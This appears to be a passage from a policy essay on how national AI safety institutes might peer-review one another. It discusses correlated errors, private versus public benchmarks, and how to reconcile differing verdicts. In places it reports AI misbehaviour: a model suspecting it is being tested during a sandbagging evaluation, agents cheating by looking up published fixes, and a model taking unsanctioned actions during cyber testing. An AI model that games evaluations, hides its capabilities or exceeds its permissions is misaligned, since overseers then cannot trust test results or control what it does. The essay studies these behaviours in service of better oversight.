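Allies may be too polite to criticize each other. FATF's record is fairly encouraging. Lawfare reports Morse's finding that at least 18 official US allies have appeared on the grey list, partly because even powerful members can intervene only on narrow technical points. But the Network is much smaller, and harsh reviewers may soon be reviewed by the people they criticized. Re-scoring helps because a lenient team that found 16 wrong grades would have to hide that number, not just soften its wording.

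The shortage of experts is a more practical problem. If AISI supplies most of the reviewers, the other institutes will in effect adopt British methods. FATF requires every member to contribute staff and will charge those that have not contributed enough by June 2031. The Network could copy this rule but let small members send one person to learn alongside experienced reviewers. Outside testers could fill some gaps if they have no recent contracts with the developers concerned.

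Governments may also pressure the reviewers or refuse to let them in. FATF makes assessors disclose conflicts of interest and sign confidentiality agreements, but no such rule would stop the White House from closing CAISI's files to a foreign team. The Network could then publish the refusal, but the effect would depend on what the institute stood to lose. Banks react to FATF's lists, but there is no similar market reaction when a government tests AI models badly. It would be easier to copy the accreditation bodies' sanction by having other institutes stop accepting a member's reports until it allows a review.

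Like most countries, China is outside the Network. This limits what peer review can achieve, because Chinese developers release some of the best open-weight models. FATF deals with non-members through regional bodies that apply the same standards, and a Chinese institute could similarly join a limited review without joining the Network. It and Singapore's institute might exchange logs from tests of an open-weight model and re-score each other's work, which would not require either to share classified tests. The two could then start comparing their grading, though they would learn little about each other's most sensitive reviews.

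### Could weapons reviewers do the same?

Much of the design would suit weapons reviews. A ministry could assess its own procedure, and foreign lawyers, doctors and engineers could interview its reviewers. The team would have to judge each finding against the host country's own treaties. FATF similarly tells its assessors to avoid narrow comparisons with their own national requirements.

Sampling old reviews would be harder, because states keep most of those files closed. The team could start with reviews of weapons the host has retired, or give reviewers in several countries the same invented file. The file might describe an autonomous weapon that correctly recognizes lawful targets in 80% of tests. Boulanin points out that whether such a figure is good enough depends on the target, the surroundings and the intended use. Comparing the reviewers' answers would show how strict each country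 is without exposing a real weapon.

Peer review has less to offer the many states with no known procedure, since there is nothing to examine. Boulanin suggests first finding out why they have none. Some may not know about the duty, some may lack money or expertise, and others may trust the country that sold them the weapon. The IAEA has an optional module for countries just starting nuclear power, and a mission modeled on it could help a ministry set up its first weapons review.

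In the talks on autonomous weapons, governments have discussed voluntary exchanges of practice, but unlike peer review, these would not let foreign experts examine a state's files. Boulanin has suggested exploring cooperation on weapons tests within military alliances, where members already share some secrets. Allies could add peer review to that cooperation without a new treaty. The Netherlands would be a good first host because it has already published many of the opinions that reviewers would want to read.

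## When differences between reviews are worth keeping

Shared tests, mutual recognition and peer review all push national institutes towards one way of working. This helps when one institute is careless and the others are not, but does harm when their shared method has a blind spot, because no government is then likely to notice it. Parks and McClelland defended variety in weapons reviews mainly because states have different needs and budgets. Variety in AI reviews is also useful because a second review protects against the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't repeat them.

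### How much a second review adds

Suppose each of two institutes misses a dangerous capability with probability 0.3. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If their reviews are identical, the second misses whatever the first misses, so the probability that both miss it is 0.3.

Real institutes probably fall somewhere between a correlation of 0, where their misses are independent, and a correlation of 1, where they always miss the same models. The probability that both miss is 0.3² + correlation × 0.3 × 0.7, so with a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195. In that case, if the first institute has missed the capability, the second has a 65% chance of missing it too.

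A second review also increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each institute raises an alarm about a safe model with probability 0.1, and the developer delays release after any alarm. Two independent reviews then delay a safe model with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

| Two reviews | Both miss a dangerous model | A safe model is late |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.145 |
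| Independent | 0.09 | 0.19 |

If 10 models in every 100 are dangerous, an independent second review catches about two more of them and delays about eight more safe ones. If the two reviews have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches one more dangerous model and delays four more safe ones. Both cases have about four needless delays for each extra dangerous model caught, but in the correlated case the second institute does the same amount of work for half the benefit.

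Whether four delays are too many depends on how the model is released. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded, so missing a danger in review is worse when the weights are open.

The benefit also depends on developers delaying deployment when either institute raises an alarm. If they delayed only when both institutes raised one, two independent reviews would let through 51% of dangerous models, far more than one review alone.

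Nobody knows the correlation between two institutes' misses, because measuring it would require a list of dangerous models that one or both had cleared. The correlation is probably well above zero. CAISI, for example, runs its agent tests with the standard agent in AISI's Inspect software, so a weakness in that agent could make both institutes underestimate the same model's abilities.

### What second evaluators have found

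Outside testers have repeatedly found problems that a developer's own staff had missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws and changed its mind only after more analysis, so a shorter review might have dismissed them. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a government finding that led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw.

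Both accounts come from the companies, which like to be seen cooperating with governments but have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. The accounts are good evidence that a government review adds something to a developer's own review, but weaker evidence that a second government's review adds something to the first, because neither company describes CAISI finding a flaw that AISI had missed, or the reverse.

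*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) reports a small experiment that comes closer to testing one outside reviewer against another, although the reviewers were AI models. Separate copies of one model audited the lead analyst's work. The first audit overturned a central claim because the analyst had read only part of the record. The second reproduced every headline number but found that a data-extraction program had missed some cases. Even closely related reviewers caught real errors, but the paper warns that auditors from the same model family may overlook the same violations. Its two main analyses were therefore also run through a different company's model.

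Different kinds of test can also reveal different things about one model. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, a testing company, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but when Apollo read its reasoning, it found clear signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected a test. An institute that looked only at the answers would have trusted the result more than the evidence justified.

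### Public tests and private ones

If every government used the same test suite, developers would have a strong reason to train for it. A developer could teach a model to refuse the specific requests used in safeguard tests without making the model much safer, or to fail the specific tasks used in tests of dangerous abilities. If those tasks enter the training data by accident, the model's scores usually rise instead, which may cause a false alarm.

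CAISI's results suggest that public tests can overstate a model's capabilities. In May 2026, CAISI reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models two months older on the benchmarks its developer had chosen. On CAISI's own suite, which CAISI had committed to beforehand, it only matched a model eight months older. Two software tests from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) show a similar pattern.

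| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (not public) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, and by 36 on the private one, PortBench. Leaked answers may not explain all of the difference between these leads, because the tests measure different skills. SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes reported bugs, while PortBench measures how well it rewrites a program in another language.

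A cleaner comparison uses public and private halves of a single test. *GIM* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, compared scores on the two halves for 47 model configurations and found a correlation of about 0.97. No model stood out as doing better on the public half, but the benchmark was new, so developers had probably had little chance to train on it.

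*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined four older benchmarks and found that leaked questions raise most models' scores by similar amounts. If that holds for the tests that governments use, leaks do little to distort comparisons between models. They distort verdicts more, because an institute compares a score with a fixed threshold, and a uniform rise can push a model over it. The paper calibrated its method on fairly small models, so the effect may differ in the largest ones.

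Keeping a test's tasks secret prevents only some kinds of cheating. CAISI found agents looking up published fixes for SWE-bench tasks, which private tasks would have prevented. But UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Two institutes with separate secret tasks could still both overrate a model if neither read the transcripts.

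### Standards that outlive their usefulness

SWE-bench Verified also shows how an early standard can keep a poor method in use. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a corrected version of an older test, and developers soon reported scores on it with almost every major release. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned it because too many answers had leaked, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). SWE-Bench Pro may not last long either. The best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for flaws as well.

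OpenAI needed only a blog post to drop SWE-bench Verified, its own benchmark. If a treaty or recognition agreement had required that benchmark, governments would have had to renegotiate before they could stop relying on it. CAISI was still reporting SWE-bench Verified results in July, which is defensible because an old test lets it compare new models with old ones, and CAISI used a private test as well.

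Standards can also favor whatever is easiest to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its own guidance that automated grading can lead testers to focus on abilities that software can score rather than the ones they care about. If one institute neglects an ability for this reason, another may still test it, but if all ten use the same automated suite, they will probably neglect the same abilities.

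### Sorting the differences

A difference between reviews is worth keeping if readers can see it and it makes two institutes less likely to make the same mistake. Most differences that cause trouble fail at least one of these tests.

| Difference | Remove or keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported settings | Remove | Readers can't tell whether the models or the testers differ |
| Incompatible scoring | Remove | The same answers get different scores |
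| Unequal access | Remove | One institute may be unable to see the problem at all |
| Separate task sets | Keep | A leak or a badly designed task spoils only one review |
| Separate expert judgement | Keep | Experts who work apart are less likely to repeat an error |
| Openly stated thresholds | Keep | Governments may accept different risks, and others can apply their own limits |

Differences in test settings are a problem only when institutes don't report them. CAISI used a special prompt from GLM-5.2's developer for its mathematics tests and disclosed that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Another institute that got the lower scores would know to check whether the prompt explained the difference.

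Institutes need a common scoring rule that specifies, for instance, whether a warning followed by harmful instructions counts as a refusal. But they can apply that rule with different AI graders, so that one grader's bias doesn't affect every country's results.

Institutes that use separate tasks can still share a small common set of tasks to compare their methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar mix for audits of AI companies, with graded "assurance levels" that standardize what auditors can claim but let them work in different ways.

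Governments can have good reasons to set different thresholds even when they agree on the evidence. A government should delay a model's release when the expected harm of allowing it exceeds the expected harm of a needless delay. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model is *k* times as harmful as delaying a safe one, that happens when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). A country that considers releasing a dangerous model nine times as harmful should delay when *p* is above 10%, and one that considers it four times as harmful should delay when *p* is above 20%. If the evidence suggests 15%, the first country should delay the release and the second should allow it.

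This argument is weaker when the harm crosses borders. A country with old hospital software can sensibly be stricter about hacking than its neighbor. But if a lenient country lets a developer release a model that helps someone start a pandemic, its neighbors bear the risk without having accepted it. They have a fair claim to be consulted on the threshold for releasing such models, though not necessarily to set it.

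### Two sound reviews, opposite verdicts

The tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro are nearly a real example of disagreement. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found it comparable on narrow cyber tasks to a model five months older. Neither institute issued a verdict, but suppose two governments each warned hospitals whenever an open-weight model came within six months of the frontier. If one relied on AISI and the other on CAISI, only the first would send a warning.

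When two institutes get different results, the first step should be to check that both tested the same version of the model. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated network attacks in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier checkpoint. That rise alone could be chance, but AISI also reports that the newer checkpoint completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. A difference in versions is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek, because its weights are public.

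Settings don't seem to explain the gap either. AISI allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, while CAISI set a different limit and counted tokens differently. But AISI found the same match when it raised its limit to 50 million.

The figures probably differ because the institutes answered different questions. CAISI's eight-month figure covers five subjects, including mathematics and science, while AISI's five-month figure covers only hacking. When both tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills, they matched it to the same older model, Claude Opus 4.6, although AISI used its own narrow tasks and CAISI used other tests. The institutes work closely together, so the comparison may not have been blind, but it suggests that separate task sets can produce consistent results on the same question.

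A government deciding whether to warn hospitals should therefore start with the cyber result, but also look at AISI's longer simulated attacks. In those, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even then. DeepSeek V4 Pro apparently had the separate skills of a fairly recent system but was worse at combining them into a full attack. With a single standard test, reviewers would have missed either its skills or its difficulty combining them.

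Some disagreements would remain after all these checks. Suppose two panels of biologists read the same transcripts, and one concludes that the model would help a novice make a pathogen while the other thinks the novice would fail even with its help. Averaging their opinions would produce a view that neither panel holds. It would be better to publish both opinions, with reasons, and test which is right by comparing novices with and without the model on a harmless substitute task. Until the results are in, the developer should treat the first panel's conclusion as a warning.

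Institutes can also issue a joint verdict. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, placed the model significantly below the latest frontier models. A joint verdict is quick and clear, but readers can't tell whether the institutes reached it separately or one persuaded the other. If each institute recorded its own findings before they talked, they could publish both sets along with the joint summary.

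### The case for a single standard

People who want one standard object first that separate reviews duplicate work. Qualified testers are scarce, and a second review before release may not be the best use of their time. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, before its public release. If he is right, a second institute might do more good by testing earlier than by repeating the pre-release review.

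Some tests are also too expensive to repeat. When OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become after hostile retraining, it asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results instead of redoing the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the reviewers' advice changed the final procedure. This is a reasonable compromise for the most expensive tests, but reviewers who rely on the company's experiments can't discover what a different experiment would have shown.

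Multiple reviews cause less delay if the institutes work at the same time, since two parallel reviews take only as long as the slower one. False alarms still hold up releases, and every extra review takes engineers' time at the developer. Extra cyber tests can also cause accidents. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while AISI was testing it.

The most serious objection is that a developer with several reviews can quote the most favorable one. Suppose ten institutes test a model with separate tasks, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. Even if every institute is competent, the lowest and most favorable of the ten scores will on average be almost 8 points below the model's true level. A developer whose model has a true score of 55% could then show the press a government score of about 47%, which is below a threshold of 50%. This problem differs from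 choosing the laxest reviewer because the developer doesn't need to know in advance which institute will give the lowest score.

A single standard test would prevent developers from choosing which government's score to cite, but so would a rule about quoting results. Institutes could announce in advance which tests they will run, as CAISI did for its suite, and publish every result. Their access agreements could require a developer that cites one government's score to cite the others. Neither this rule nor a single government standard would have stopped DeepSeek from choosing flattering benchmarks for its own report, since DeepSeek ran those tests itself.
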